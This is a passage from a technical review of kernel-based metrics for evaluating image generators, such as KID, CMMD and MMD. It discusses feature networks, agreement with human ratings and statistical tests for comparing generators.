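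Memory can be a tighter limit than time, because a full kernel matrix for 30,000 images has 900 million entries, or 3.6 gigabytes at four bytes each. The block estimator avoids this by splitting the images into blocks, computing the unbiased estimate within each block and averaging the results. The average is still unbiased, and the only drawback is some extra noise, because images in different blocks are never compared. Averaging doesn't remove the bias of FID, so the mean of a hundred FIDs computed on 1,000 images each is less noisy than a single one but just as biased.

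### Subsets of 1,000 and the number after the ±

Bińkowski and colleagues computed KID on 1,000 images at a time and repeated this 100 times, which is still common practice. Lightning AI's *Kernel Inception Distance* page lists 100 random subsets of 1,000 images as the defaults in TorchMetrics, a widely used library. MMEditing has the same defaults and lets users choose the biased or unbiased form, and AIMET Lab's *synthval.metrics.KernelDistance* uses 100 subsets of at most 1,000 images. Mimicry instead sets the subset size by dividing the number of images by the number of subsets, so 50,000 images and 10 subsets would give 5,000 images per subset.

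The subset size doesn't change the expected value of the unbiased estimate, but it does change the spread reported after the ±. TorchMetrics and Mimicry return the standard deviation over subsets, which for generator B would be more than twice as large with subsets of 1,000 as with subsets of 5,000. Imaginaire returns the variance, so a reader who mistakes its second number for a standard deviation would think the result far more precise than it is.

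Even when labelled correctly, the standard deviation over subsets only describes how much the estimate varies from one group of 1,000 images to another. It isn't the uncertainty of the reported KID, which is an average over 100 such groups. Dividing by √100 would give that uncertainty if the groups were independent, but they usually overlap. With 10,000 images in each set, 100 subsets of 1,000 use each image about ten times.

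For generator B with 10,000 images in each set, the standard deviation over subsets would be about 0.012, and dividing by 10 gives 0.0012. The actual standard deviation of the average is about 0.004, roughly a third of the first figure and more than three times the second. Drawing more subsets would shrink the second figure further without adding information about the generator. Ten subsets with no images in common would give the correct standard deviation, since 0.0125/√10 ≈ 0.004.

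The example in the TorchMetrics documentation draws 100 subsets of 50 images from sets of only 100, so any two subsets of the same set share half their images on average. It prints a KID of 0.0312 with a standard deviation of 0.0025.

None of these figures includes the variation in KID that comes from choosing a different reference set. They also apply to a single trained generator, and training the same model again from a different random start would give a different KID.

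### Evaluating with 5,000 images

Jayasumana and colleagues evaluated one Stable Diffusion model (an open text-to-image system) on random subsets of a 30,000-image set from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID, while CMMD was consistent even with small sets. This is partly because CMMD has almost no bias, and partly because at its wide bandwidth it mostly compares two average vectors and needs no covariance matrix.

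Berthet and colleagues designed *MIND* (Monge Inception Distance) to need few images as well, but without using a kernel. It projects each image's Inception features onto a random direction, which gives one number per image. It then sorts the numbers for the generated and the real images separately and averages the squared differences between numbers of the same rank. If the generated images give 5 and 1 and the real ones 2 and 3, the sorted lists are (1, 5) and (2, 3), and the result is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. MIND averages this result over up to 1,000 random directions and multiplies by about 6,000 to bring the values near those of FID.

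Sorting is fast, and no step needs a matrix of all pairs. In the reported tests with 5,000 images, MIND took less than a hundredth of FID's computing time and less than a tenth of the memory of either FID or MMD. On a diffusion model trained on 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, MIND with 5,000 images correlated closely with FID at 50,000. MIND needed 5,000 images to reliably distinguish the model's images from real ones, while FID needed more than 10,000.

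Their experiments are also good evidence for MMD. In 512 trials at each sample size, they checked how often each metric put five stages of training in the right order, and MMD did about as well as MIND. With at least 5,000 images, the two also did equally well at ordering levels of blur, added squares and contamination with celebrity faces, and FID did worse on all three. So MIND's advantages over MMD are that it uses less memory and has no bandwidth to choose, while both can use 5,000 images instead of 50,000. They didn't test ordering two finished models of similar quality, which may be harder than ordering stages of one model's training.

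MIND did resist deliberate manipulation better than FID and MMD. Berthet and colleagues took 4,096 copies of one image and changed the pixels imperceptibly so that the copies' features matched the mean and covariance of real images' features. FID fell to 11.2% of its starting value, MMD to 12.2% and MIND to 31.1%. All three therefore rated 4,096 visually identical pictures as much closer to real images than before. Their MMD used a Gaussian kernel, which is characteristic, so matching only the first two moments wouldn't bring it to zero, even if the match were exact. It still fell nearly as far as FID.

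## Which image features should be compared, and do the results agree with human judgement?

KID and CMMD compare feature vectors, so a difference between images affects the scores only if it changes the vectors. Suppose a network gives each image two features, one that is 1 for a dog and 0 otherwise, and one that measures sharpness from 0 to 1. All the real images have sharpness 1, and half of them show dogs. Half of generator C's images also show dogs, but their sharpness is only 0.4. Generator D's images have sharpness 1, but only 30% of them show dogs. With the linear kernel, the squared MMD is the squared distance between the average vectors, which is 0.6² = 0.36 for C and 0.2² = 0.04 for D.

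Suppose another network is trained to be much less sensitive to sharpness, so its sharpness feature is only a tenth as large. D's squared MMD is still 0.04, but C's drops to 0.06² = 0.0036, so the blurry generator now scores better, even though the images and the kernel are the same as before. CMMD works almost like this, because at its wide bandwidth it mostly compares average vectors.

### What the networks learned

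Training rewarded Inception-v3 only for naming the single prominent object in each ImageNet photograph. CLIP learned to match images with captions, which usually name the things in a picture and seldom mention its grain or sharpness. DINOv2, a network from Meta, learned without labels or captions by predicting the features of one view of an image from a different view. Its 2025 successor, DINOv3, also learns without labels.

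*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) uses heat maps to find the parts of an image that most affect the Fréchet distance under each network.

| Network | Task it learned | Training images | What most affects the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Choose one of 1,000 classes | about 1 million | A single object that matches the predicted class |
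| CLIP | Match images with captions | 400 million in the original version | A few main objects, such as eyes, lips or beds |
| DINOv2 | Match two views of one image | 142 million | The main objects and the overall layout |
| MAE | Fill in hidden patches | about 1.3 million | Textures and shapes across the image |

With Inception-v3, the influential parts of a face photograph were typically outside the face. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on more images and more classes, had similar problems, so the classification task seems to be the cause more than the network's age.

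MAE's features are sensitive to texture, but they are not ideal for judging image quality because they barely distinguish one photograph from another. They do agree with people about distorted image patches. Stein and colleagues used an existing set of comparisons in which people chose which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. MAE and data2vec, a similar network, matched people's choices best. SimCLR, which learns to give similar outputs for heavily altered copies of an image, matched them worst. The Vendi score estimates how many distinct images a set effectively contains, and for 100 ImageNet photographs of one class it averaged 1.1 with MAE, 6.0 with Inception-v3 and 15.9 with DINOv2.

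In *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022) compared Inception-v3 and CLIP features on pictures of wild animals. For each model, they fitted a Gaussian to the features of real pictures and looked at the generated pictures that were least probable under it. Many of the outliers found with CLIP were visibly malformed, whereas most of those found with Inception looked like ordinary animals. They compared only a few images by eye, but saw the same pattern on other datasets outside ImageNet.

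Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, object to using any of these networks to extract features. Networks that learn to recognise things learn to ignore changes in texture and sharpness, which people notice. Most of them also average their features over all positions in the image, which weakens the effect of a local fault such as a misplaced hand. Jia and colleagues also cite a theorem from information theory that features can't contain more information about an image's quality than the image itself. This applies to every feature network, including theirs, so it doesn't show how much any particular network loses.

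### Resizing and compression

Feature networks usually take images of a fixed size, so most evaluations resize the images first, and the resizing method can change the score. Stein and colleagues got an FID of 5.30 for StyleGAN2-ada, a face generator, where its developers had reported 4.30. They traced the whole difference to the filter used to shrink the real photographs from 1,024 to 256 pixels across, which was Lanczos in their evaluation and box in the developers'. The generator had presumably learned from box-filtered photographs and reproduced their slight softness. In the same evaluation, three other face generators had FIDs of 2.11, 2.26 and 2.89, so changing the filter shifted FID by more than the gap between the best and the third best.

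Stein and colleagues measured a score of 8.11 for a latent diffusion model of faces, compared with a published score of 4.98. Their settings seemed to match the published ones, and they never found the cause of the difference.

Jayasumana and colleagues report in their supplement that CMMD rises with the strength of JPEG compression, as it does with blur and noise. If the reference photographs are JPEG files and the generated images aren't, part of the distance comes from the file format. Giving both sets the same crop, resizing filter, final size and compression avoids this. Papers should also state these choices. Stein and colleagues found that papers on ImageNet often omit how the photographs were prepared.

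### The experiments behind CMMD

In their 2024 paper on CMMD, Jayasumana and colleagues report one comparison with human raters. They made a worse version of Muse, which refines its images in steps, by stopping it early. The full model ran 24 steps at low resolution and 8 at high resolution, and the early-stopped one ran 20 and 3. Both used the same random seeds so that each pair of images had the same content. For each of 1,633 prompts, three people chose the better-looking image or said they had no preference, and a model won the prompt if at least two of them chose its image.

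| | Full Muse | Early-stopped Muse |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| CMMD | 0.721 | 0.951 |
| KID | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| FID | 21.40 | 18.42 |

Lower is better for all three metrics, so only CMMD agreed with the raters. However, the raters saw images generated from PartiPrompts, a collection of test prompts, while the metrics compared images generated from COCO captions with COCO photographs. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, and a random choice between them would agree with the raters half the time. The fixed seeds kept the content the same, so the test concerned visual quality and barely measured variety.

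Jayasumana and colleagues also measured Muse's images after each of its eight high-resolution steps. The images visibly improved, and CMMD fell at every step while FID rose. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, they measured the last five of 100 steps. CMMD fell throughout, but FID rose over the last two.

The other test damaged images using VQGAN, an image autoencoder that converts a picture into a grid of codes from a fixed list and can turn the codes back into a picture. Jayasumana and colleagues replaced each code with a random one with probability p and decoded the result. At p = 0.2 the damage to Muse's images was obvious, and CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. When they damaged COCO photographs the same way and compared them with the originals, FID improved over the first few levels of damage, while CMMD worsened at every level.

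### Was it the network or the kernel?

CMMD differs from FID in both its network and its distance, so these experiments don't show which change helped. Jayasumana and colleagues list the advantages of all four combinations of Inception or CLIP with a Fréchet distance or an MMD, but they give no results for a Fréchet distance on CLIP features. In the Muse comparison, KID, which is an MMD on Inception features, was wrong in the same way as FID, so replacing only the Fréchet distance didn't help there.

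Stein and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They generated images from 41 models trained on four datasets and recruited 1,036 people, who gave more than 207,000 judgements. Each person labelled 200 images as real or fake, half of them real and half from a single generator. The researchers ranked the generators by how often people were wrong, where 50% meant that people could not tell the fakes from photographs. They also computed 17 metrics, using up to nine feature networks.

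The Fréchet distance and the kernel distance (a squared MMD with KID's cubic kernel) ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same network, but changing the network made a large difference. The table gives the results for bedroom photographs, and lower values are better for both metrics.

| Generator | Human error rate | FID | Kernel distance, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM (diffusion) | 38.7% | 2.20 | 0.13 |
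| iDDPM (diffusion) | 29.7% | 4.54 | 0.45 |
| DDPM (diffusion) | 26.7% | 5.18 | 0.65 |
| StyleGAN (GAN) | 21.7% | 2.65 | 0.72 |
| Unleashing Transformers | 20.9% | 3.58 | 1.48 |
| Consistency model | 15.5% | 8.27 | 1.66 |
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | 14.8% | 1.79 | 2.05 |
| Projected GAN | 14.2% | 2.23 | 2.43 |

The kernel distance on DINOv2 features ranks all eight generators in the same order as people do. The Fréchet distance on the same features swaps one neighbouring pair. FID ranks first the generator that people ranked seventh, and the rank correlation between FID and human judgement is −0.17.

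Results on the other datasets are mixed. On ImageNet, the rank correlation with people is −0.15 for FID and 0.84 for the Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features. On faces, DINOv2 doesn't improve agreement with people, as the rank correlation is 0.42 for FID and 0.33 for the kernel distance on DINOv2 features. On the small images of CIFAR-10, Inception-v3 already agreed with people fairly well. Stein and colleagues recommend DINOv2 for evaluating natural images in general, but their evidence is strong for bedrooms and ImageNet and weak for faces.

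They also found that small versions of CLIP agreed with human judgement much less than the large version did. This may explain why they rated CLIP-B/32, a small version, less favourably than Betzalel and colleagues had in an earlier study.

Even a perfect distance should sometimes disagree with these raters, because people who look at one image at a time can't notice missing variety. Two of the ImageNet generators were the same diffusion model, DiT, with weak and strong guidance, a setting that makes images more typical of their class. Strong guidance fooled people more often (33.0% against 28.6%), but variety within each class, measured by the Vendi score, fell from 14.2 to 5.6, compared with 15.9 for real photographs. The Fréchet distance on DINOv2 features was slightly worse with strong guidance (99 against 79).

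### When only the kernel changes

Other studies hold the network fixed and find that the choice of distance can matter, depending on the task. Radzikowski and Modrzejewski shrank sets of feature vectors evenly, as would happen if a generator's images became less varied. A Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth detected the contraction in every run in all five feature spaces, while the cubic kernel missed it in most runs.

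Betzalel and colleagues tested distances on Inception features against a known divergence instead of human ratings. They sampled 100,000 small images from Image-GPT, a model that gives the exact probability of each image, trained other models on most of them, and calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained model and Image-GPT. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.78 between KID and this divergence, 0.70 for FID, and 0.81 for the bias-corrected FID∞. This suggests that much of KID's advantage over FID came from its lack of bias.

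*Direct Motion Models for Assessing Generated Videos* (2025) replaced the Fréchet distance with an MMD for several video networks, which made the measurements much more sensitive to errors in motion for every network. The highest sensitivity came mainly from three negative MMD estimates that the researchers had replaced with 0.000001, so that network's lead is largely an artefact.

Jia and colleagues made the most direct comparison of networks and distances against human preferences. They used HPDv3, a large collection of human votes on images, to rank nine generators and a set of real photographs. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with the human ranking.

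| Network | Fréchet distance | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.648 (FID) | 0.515 (KID) |
| CLIP | 0.491 | 0.527 (CMMD) |
| DINO | 0.782 | not reported |

Changing the distance shifted the correlation by 0.13 for Inception-v3 and 0.04 for CLIP, while changing the network under the Fréchet distance shifted it by up to 0.29. This agrees with Stein and colleagues that the choice of network matters, but CMMD did worse than FID here. With only ten items, a correlation of 0.6 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.9, so most of these differences could be due to chance.

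Jia and colleagues also report correlations for six generators on another benchmark, AGIQA: 0.771 for FID, 0.657 for CMMD and 0.486 for KID. These don't match the correlations calculated from the scores listed beside them, which are 0.26 for FID, 0.49 for CMMD and −0.14 for KID and put CMMD ahead of both Inception metrics.

### Realism and preference

These comparisons don't all use the same kind of human judgement. Stein and colleagues asked people whether an image was real, while preference benchmarks record which image people like better. An attractive image that follows the prompt can win a preference comparison without looking much like a photograph.

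Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, compared existing metrics with human preferences on three sets of prompts. The table gives squared correlations.

| Prompts | Systems compared | FID | Fréchet distance, DINOv2 | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| PartiPrompts | 4 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
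| COCO | 9 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.22 |

CMMD looks best on HPDv2. On PartiPrompts, all three metrics rank the four generators in the same order as people do, but the reference images there were the ones people liked best for each prompt. The most popular generator therefore supplied many of its own reference images and was bound to be close to them.

The COCO row reports squared correlations, which don't show that all three metrics tended to rank the models in the opposite order to people. CMMD ordered fewer than a third of the pairs as people did. It gave its best score to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people ranked last of the nine models, and put FLUX.1, their favourite, eighth. The reference images were ordinary COCO photographs, while the human ranking came from a public website where people vote between images made from other prompts. Stable Diffusion 1.5's plainer pictures may well be closer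 to COCO photographs than the polished ones that win votes.

Some of these CMMD values are also impossible under the published settings. They go as high as 66, but CMMD can't exceed about 40 with vectors of length 1 and a bandwidth of 10. Koo and colleagues must have used different settings, so their results may not carry over to the standard CMMD.

Koo and colleagues also tried 43 image networks in their own metric, a Fréchet distance that takes the prompt into account. On COCO, newer networks such as DINOv2 generally matched human rankings better than Inception-v3. But neither more training images nor larger input sizes reliably improved agreement on PartiPrompts. The average correlation was 0.76 for networks with 299-pixel inputs, the size Inception uses, and 0.56 for those with 1,024-pixel inputs.

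*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) argues that such findings seem contradictory because people read a distance between distributions as a measure of each image's quality. In *A Distributional Evaluation of Generative Image Models*, Tam and Engelhardt (2025) argue that people can judge whether one picture looks real but are poor at judging whether a collection has the right proportions. Both arguments are reasons not to treat agreement with human preference as the only test of a metric, but neither excuses a metric that improves when someone damages the images, as FID did in the VQGAN test.

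*Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) calls CMMD the modern standard for perceptual quality but reports it only as a partial reference, because CMMD gives worse scores for the added variety that the proposed method is designed to produce.

### Texture

CMMD's features come from near the end of CLIP, where they mostly reflect what a picture shows. *Gram-MMD*, which Napolitano and Nguyen published in April 2026, uses an intermediate layer instead. Such a layer has many channels that respond to different patterns, and each channel has a value at every position in the image. *Gram-MMD* multiplies the values of every pair of channels and averages the products over all positions. If one channel responds to stripes and another to green, their average product is large when green stripes are common, wherever they are in the picture. *Gram-MMD*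 uses these averages as the image's vector and then computes the squared MMD as usual.

Napolitano and Nguyen tried 780 combinations of network, layer and bandwidth on 50 COCO photographs, which they damaged in 20 ways at ten strengths. They looked for combinations whose distance rose steadily with the damage. The encoders of image autoencoders did best, and one of them, DC-AE, took 11 of the top 20 places. Unlike a classifier or CLIP, an autoencoder has to keep enough detail to reconstruct the picture.

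*Gram-MMD* then compared its metric with CMMD on KADID-10k, a set of 10,125 damaged photographs with human quality ratings. Every version of the metric tested followed the ratings more closely than CMMD did. The paper contradicts itself on whether higher ratings mean better or worse quality, but the result makes sense if they mean better quality, which is how the paper orders the images. Its metric also had an advantage because it was tuned on 20 kinds of damage from KADID-10k's list of 25, while CMMD was not.

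A fairer test used 480 AI-generated images that at least 23 people each had rated for realism from 0 to 100. Napolitano and Nguyen sorted the images into 24 groups of 20 by rating and used Gram-MMD and CMMD to measure each group's distance from 1,000 COCO photographs. Gram-MMD fell as the ratings rose. CMMD also fell up to a rating of about 60, but above that it no longer followed the ratings. Groups of 20 images are small, so some of this may be noise. Still, one would expect features that mostly describe content to be insensitive to differences among the more realistic images.

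Their last experiment is harder to interpret. It compared KITTI, a collection of real street scenes filmed from a car, with Virtual KITTI 2, a computer-generated imitation of those scenes, and with Stanford Cars, real photographs of vehicles in other settings. CMMD from KITTI was 0.494 for Virtual KITTI 2 and 0.517 for Stanford Cars. Napolitano and Nguyen call this an error because the real images should be closer. It is an error for a metric of realism, but when comparing distributions it is reasonable for imitation street scenes to be closer to real street scenes than pictures of parked cars are.

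*Gram-MMD* put the real photographs about 97 times closer than the imitation, but its two values were 0.00000000003 and 0.000000003. With 1,000 images per set and the median bandwidth, sampling noise should be thousands of times larger than either value, so the ratio needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### Medical images

Networks trained on everyday photographs might fail on medical scans. ImageNet's classes describe animals and household objects, while a tumour may change only a small part of a scan. Stein and colleagues explicitly left open whether their recommendation of DINOv2 extends to medical images, because all their datasets showed things that anyone can recognise.

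Some evidence suggests that FID does badly outside ordinary photographs. Jia and colleagues collected 210,000 generated images in 62 visual forms, including medical images, diagrams and paintings, and had experts rate each one. FID scores matched the experts' ratings much less closely on forms such as sketches and collages than on photographs. Their own metric uses an autoencoder to represent each image as 128 codes, then compares how often each code occurs in the two sets. Its rank correlation with the experts averaged 0.87 across 21 visual domains, including medical ones. The success of autoencoders here and in *Gram-MMD* suggests that features which preserve detail are worth trying on scans, although in both cases the evidence comes from the people who proposed the metric.

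One response is to use specialised metrics, such as the M3-Score for radiology. Another is to keep the Fréchet distance and change the feature network. *Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) treats the network as a free choice, with FID as the special case that uses Inception-v3. It also uses the distance as a training objective. If the same network is then used for evaluation, a low distance is weak evidence of image quality, because the generator was trained to reduce it. Bińkowski and colleagues gave KID a different kernel from the ones their generators trained against for the same reason.

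A metric's name doesn't always identify the calculation either. The standard KID uses a cubic kernel, but *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance* (2025), which concerns retinal images, gives a rational quadratic kernel as its example for KID. Two retinal studies could therefore both report KID but use different kernels.

Human realism ratings are also a less suitable standard in medicine. Many synthetic scans are made to train other software, and Stein and colleagues note that the best generator for that purpose may not be the one whose images look most real. Tam and Engelhardt want synthetic medical data to match the real data in its extremes as well as its averages, since researchers often lack unusual cases. Judging whether each scan looks real does not test for this match.

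## How can one tell whether a difference between two generators is real?

KID was 0.0105 for the full version of Muse and 0.0080 for the early-stopped one. Even with the same features, kernel and reference set, a gap like this could come from which images happened to be generated. Statistical tests can rule that out, but the right test depends on the question.

| Question | Null hypothesis | Test |
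|---|---|---|
| Does the generator differ from the real images at all? | The two distributions are the same | Two-sample test |
| Which of two generators is closer to the real images? | The one with the lower score isn't really closer | Relative similarity test |
| Is the generator close enough? | The distance is at most a chosen limit | Closeness test |

The null hypothesis is what we assume until the data contradict it. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. We reject the hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level chosen in advance, usually 5%.

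### Does the generator differ at all?

For a two-sample test, we need to know how large the estimated squared MMD can get by chance when P = Q. Take the perfect generator in the running example, which makes half cats and half dogs, with 1,000 images in each set. About 68% of the estimates are slightly negative, none is below about −0.0005, and 5% are above 0.0014. The distribution is lopsided, and *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* gives its general form for n images in each set:

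$$n\,\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2_u \to \sum_i \lambda_i\,(Z_i^2 - 2)$$

The Zᵢ are independent normal variables with variance 2, and the weights λᵢ depend on the kernel and on P. The example has a single weight of 1/4, but a Gaussian kernel on image features generally gives infinitely many. Since P is unknown, we can't calculate the 5% threshold directly, as *A permutation-free kernel two-sample test* (2022) points out.

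When P and Q differ, the estimate is roughly normal around the true distance, which is 0.125 for generator B.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) derived thresholds that are valid for any distribution if the kernel is bounded, but these are very conservative. With 1,000 images in each set and kernel values between 0 and 1, their threshold for the unbiased estimate is 0.22, so the test would usually miss even generator B.

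The usual solution is a permutation test. If P = Q, the labels "generated" and "real" are arbitrary, and shuffling them shows how much the estimate varies by chance:

1. Compute the estimate for the actual two sets.
2. Pool all the images, shuffle them and deal them into two sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the estimate for the shuffled sets, and repeat the shuffling, say, 499 times.
4. Count the shuffles whose estimate is at least as large as the actual one, add 1, and divide by 500. This is the p-value.

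Suppose the generator has produced four images of cats and the reference set contains four images of dogs. There are only 70 ways to split these eight images into a generated set and a reference set of four each, so we can list them all.

| How the deal splits the cats | Number of deals | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Four and none | 2 | 1 |
| Three and one | 32 | 0.125 |
| Two and two | 36 | −0.167 |

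Only 2 of the 70 deals give an estimate as large as the actual one, so the p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. If the generator had produced three cats and a dog, and the reference set had contained one cat and three dogs, the p-value would be 34/70, or 0.49. The estimate averages exactly zero over all 70 deals, as an unbiased estimate should.

*MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test* (2021) proves that, for a fixed kernel, this procedure keeps the false alarm rate at the chosen level for any sample size. With generator B and 1,000 images in each set, the permutation threshold would be about 0.0016, far below 0.125.

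We learn little about an image generator by rejecting the null hypothesis, because practically all generators differ from the reference in some way, and a good test will detect the difference given enough images. Chen tested 24 combinations of class and setting for one diffusion model, and all of them had a p-value of 0.002, the smallest possible with 499 shuffles, so the p-values can't be used to rank the settings.

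A high p-value doesn't prove that a generator is good either, because the test may have low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose a generator makes 55% cats instead of 50%, which gives a squared MMD of 0.0025. A test at the 5% level detects this difference about 11% of the time with 100 images in each set, 61% with 1,000 and 99% with 4,000.

Gretton and colleagues also show that no test can guarantee power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the difference. Suppose a generator has stored a million random photographs and outputs them at random. More than 60% of the time, a sample of 1,000 contains no repeats, and it then has the same distribution as a fresh sample of 1,000 photographs. No test on those images could detect the difference, with any kernel.

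### Which of two generators is closer?

Comparing two p-values from two-sample tests wouldn't answer this, since both are usually as small as they can be. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015), in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, test the difference between the two distances instead. Let D̂₁ and D̂₂ be the estimated squared MMDs of generators 1 and 2 from the same reference set. The null hypothesis is that generator 1 is at least as close as generator 2, and the p-value is

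$$p = \Phi\left(-\frac{\hat D_1 - \hat D_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\hat D_1) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat D_2) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat D_1, \hat D_2)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A small p-value means that generator 2 is closer.

The covariance arises because both estimates use the same real images. Suppose 62% of one generator's images are cats and 60% of another's are, while 50% of real images are cats. The squared MMDs are 0.0144 and 0.0100. If the reference set happens to contain 51% cats, they become about 0.0121 and 0.0081. Both generators look better than they are, but the gap between them changes only from 0.0044 to 0.0040.

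The reference set causes about half the variance of each estimate here, but less than 2% of the variance of their difference. With 5,000 images in each set, an estimated gap of 0.0044 has a p-value of about 0.02. If we treated the two estimates as independent, the p-value would be 0.08 and we would not reject the null hypothesis. Splitting the reference set in half would make the estimates independent, but each would use fewer real images, and Bounliphone and colleagues found in simulations that this gave the test less power.

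The real–real term cancels, so this also tests which generator has the better average kernel score. Sutherland and Deka derive the variance of the difference without that term. They also include some small terms that the original test left out, which can matter when there are few images.

The test assumes that neither generator matches the reference exactly, because the estimate for a perfect generator isn't normally distributed. That is a safe assumption for most image generators, but the normal approximation can be poor when a generator is very close to the reference and the samples are small.

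Bounliphone and colleagues trained 48 small networks to generate handwritten digits, using different settings, and compared them in pairs with the test. Networks with fewer layers in the generator were significantly closer to real digits in 393 pairs, networks with more layers in 105, and only 14 pairs were inconclusive. So someone who compared one network of each kind would have about a one-in-five chance of a significant result in the wrong direction. The test compares two trained networks, so a small p-value doesn't show that one design is better than the other. To show that, we would have to train each design several times.

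Bińkowski and colleagues used the test to decide when to lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the network. Many training schemes lower it once progress stops. Every 2,000 steps, they compared the current generator with the one from 20,000 steps earlier, using KID's kernel and features. If the test failed to show an improvement three times in a row, they halved the learning rate. They didn't have to choose how big a drop in KID counts as progress, but the number of images per test still affects this. With more images, the test would detect smaller improvements and the learning rate would stay high for longer.

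### Is it close enough?

A closeness test has the null hypothesis that the distance between two distributions is at most a chosen limit ε. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *A Kernel Distribution Closeness Testing*, suggest setting ε to the distance between two distributions whose difference is known to be acceptable. For example, they measured the distance between CIFAR-10 photographs and slightly altered copies, then tested whether copies altered in other ways were further from the originals.

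The threshold comes from the normal approximation, which at the 5% level gives ε plus 1.645 standard deviations of the estimate. Shuffling doesn't work here because it simulates two identical distributions, while the null hypothesis allows them to differ.

They argue that squared MMD is the wrong distance for this purpose. With a Gaussian kernel, they constructed pairs of distributions that all had a squared MMD of 0.15 but different amounts of spread. Pairs with less spread had smaller p-values in a two-sample test, so they count those pairs as less close. Their alternative is norm-adaptive MMD:

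$$\mathrm{NAMMD}(P, Q) = \frac{\lVert \mu_P - \mu_Q \rVert^2}{4K - \lVert \mu_P \rVert^2 - \lVert \mu_Q \rVert^2}$$

K is the kernel's upper limit, which is 1 for a Gaussian kernel. The two subtracted terms are the average similarities within each distribution. When the images in each set are alike, these terms are large, which makes the denominator smaller and the result larger.

Norm-adaptive MMD can reverse the order of two pairs only if their squared MMDs are within a factor of two of each other, because the average similarities lie between 0 and K and the denominator therefore lies between 2K and 4K. The correction would make almost no difference to CMMD, where every similarity is at least 0.98 and the denominator is between 2 and 2.04.

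A pair that is easier to tell apart may also not really be less close. Suppose that images of the same type have similarity 1 and images of different types have similarity 0. In one comparison, the real images are all cats and the generator makes half cats and half cars. In another, the real images are split equally among four types, and the generated images are split equally among four other types. The squared MMD is 0.5 in both cases. Norm-adaptive MMD is 0.2 for the generator that is half right and 0.14 for the one that is completely wrong, so the completely wrong generator is closer to the real images by that measure.

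Norm-adaptive MMD gave a modest gain in power over squared MMD in Zhou and colleagues' experiments. Over five datasets and four values of ε, the average power of the closeness test was 95% to 98% with norm-adaptive MMD and 92% to 97% with squared MMD.

The null hypothesis is the bigger problem for someone who wants to show that a generator is good enough. The test assumes that the generator is within the limit unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes it easier to pass. Suppose the limit on squared MMD is 0.1 and generator B is at 0.125. With 100 images in each set, the threshold is about 0.165 and B usually passes. With 1,000 images, the threshold is about 0.121 and B fails more often than not.

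It is safer to reverse the hypotheses and accept a generator only if its estimate plus 1.645 standard deviations is below the limit, because a small sample then makes acceptance less likely. If the limit were 0.15, B would typically pass with 1,000 images, where the sum is 0.146, and fail with 100 images, where it is about 0.19.

### Choosing a kernel for power

For large n, the power of a two-sample test is approximately

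$$\Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where σ/√n is the standard deviation of the estimate and r/n is the threshold. The first term grows with n and the second shrinks, so the best kernel is roughly the one with the largest ratio MMD²/σ.

A kernel that gives a larger distance isn't necessarily better at detecting a difference. Changing the similarity of cats and dogs from 0.5 to 0 doubles generator A's squared MMD from 0.25 to 0.5, but it also doubles σ from 0.5 to 1, so their ratio stays the same.

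Sutherland and colleagues proposed choosing the kernel that maximises an estimate of this ratio on one part of the images and running the test on the rest. If we used the same images for both steps, the kernel would fit accidental differences between the two samples, and a valid permutation test would have to choose the kernel again for every shuffle. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* proves that with enough data this method finds the best kernel in a given family, even when the kernel includes a neural network with hundreds of thousands of parameters.

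A flexible kernel helps when the difference between two distributions varies from place to place. In one of the paper's examples, both distributions have nine clusters in the same positions, but the clusters are round in one and stretched in varying directions in the other. A Gaussian kernel has the same width everywhere and in every direction, so it needs many more samples than the learned kernel to detect the difference.

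A kernel chosen this way is good for detecting a difference between two particular distributions, but not for a leaderboard, because each generator would get its own kernel and the distances wouldn't be comparable. KID uses the same kernel for every generator, but its power then depends on whether Inception features, which were learned for a different task, capture the difference.

Biggs, Schrab and Gretton (2023) compute the MMD with several kernels without splitting the data. They normalise the values and combine them with a weighted soft maximum, a smooth version of the maximum. The kernels may depend on the pooled images but not on which images are real, so shuffling the labels does not change them.

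The median distance between pooled images also has this property, which makes it a convenient bandwidth. Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014), in *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, explain why it often works. They studied distributions that differ only in their means, using a faster version of the estimate in which each image appears in only one comparison. In this setting, power doesn't depend on the bandwidth as long as the bandwidth grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the number of features, and the median distance meets this condition.

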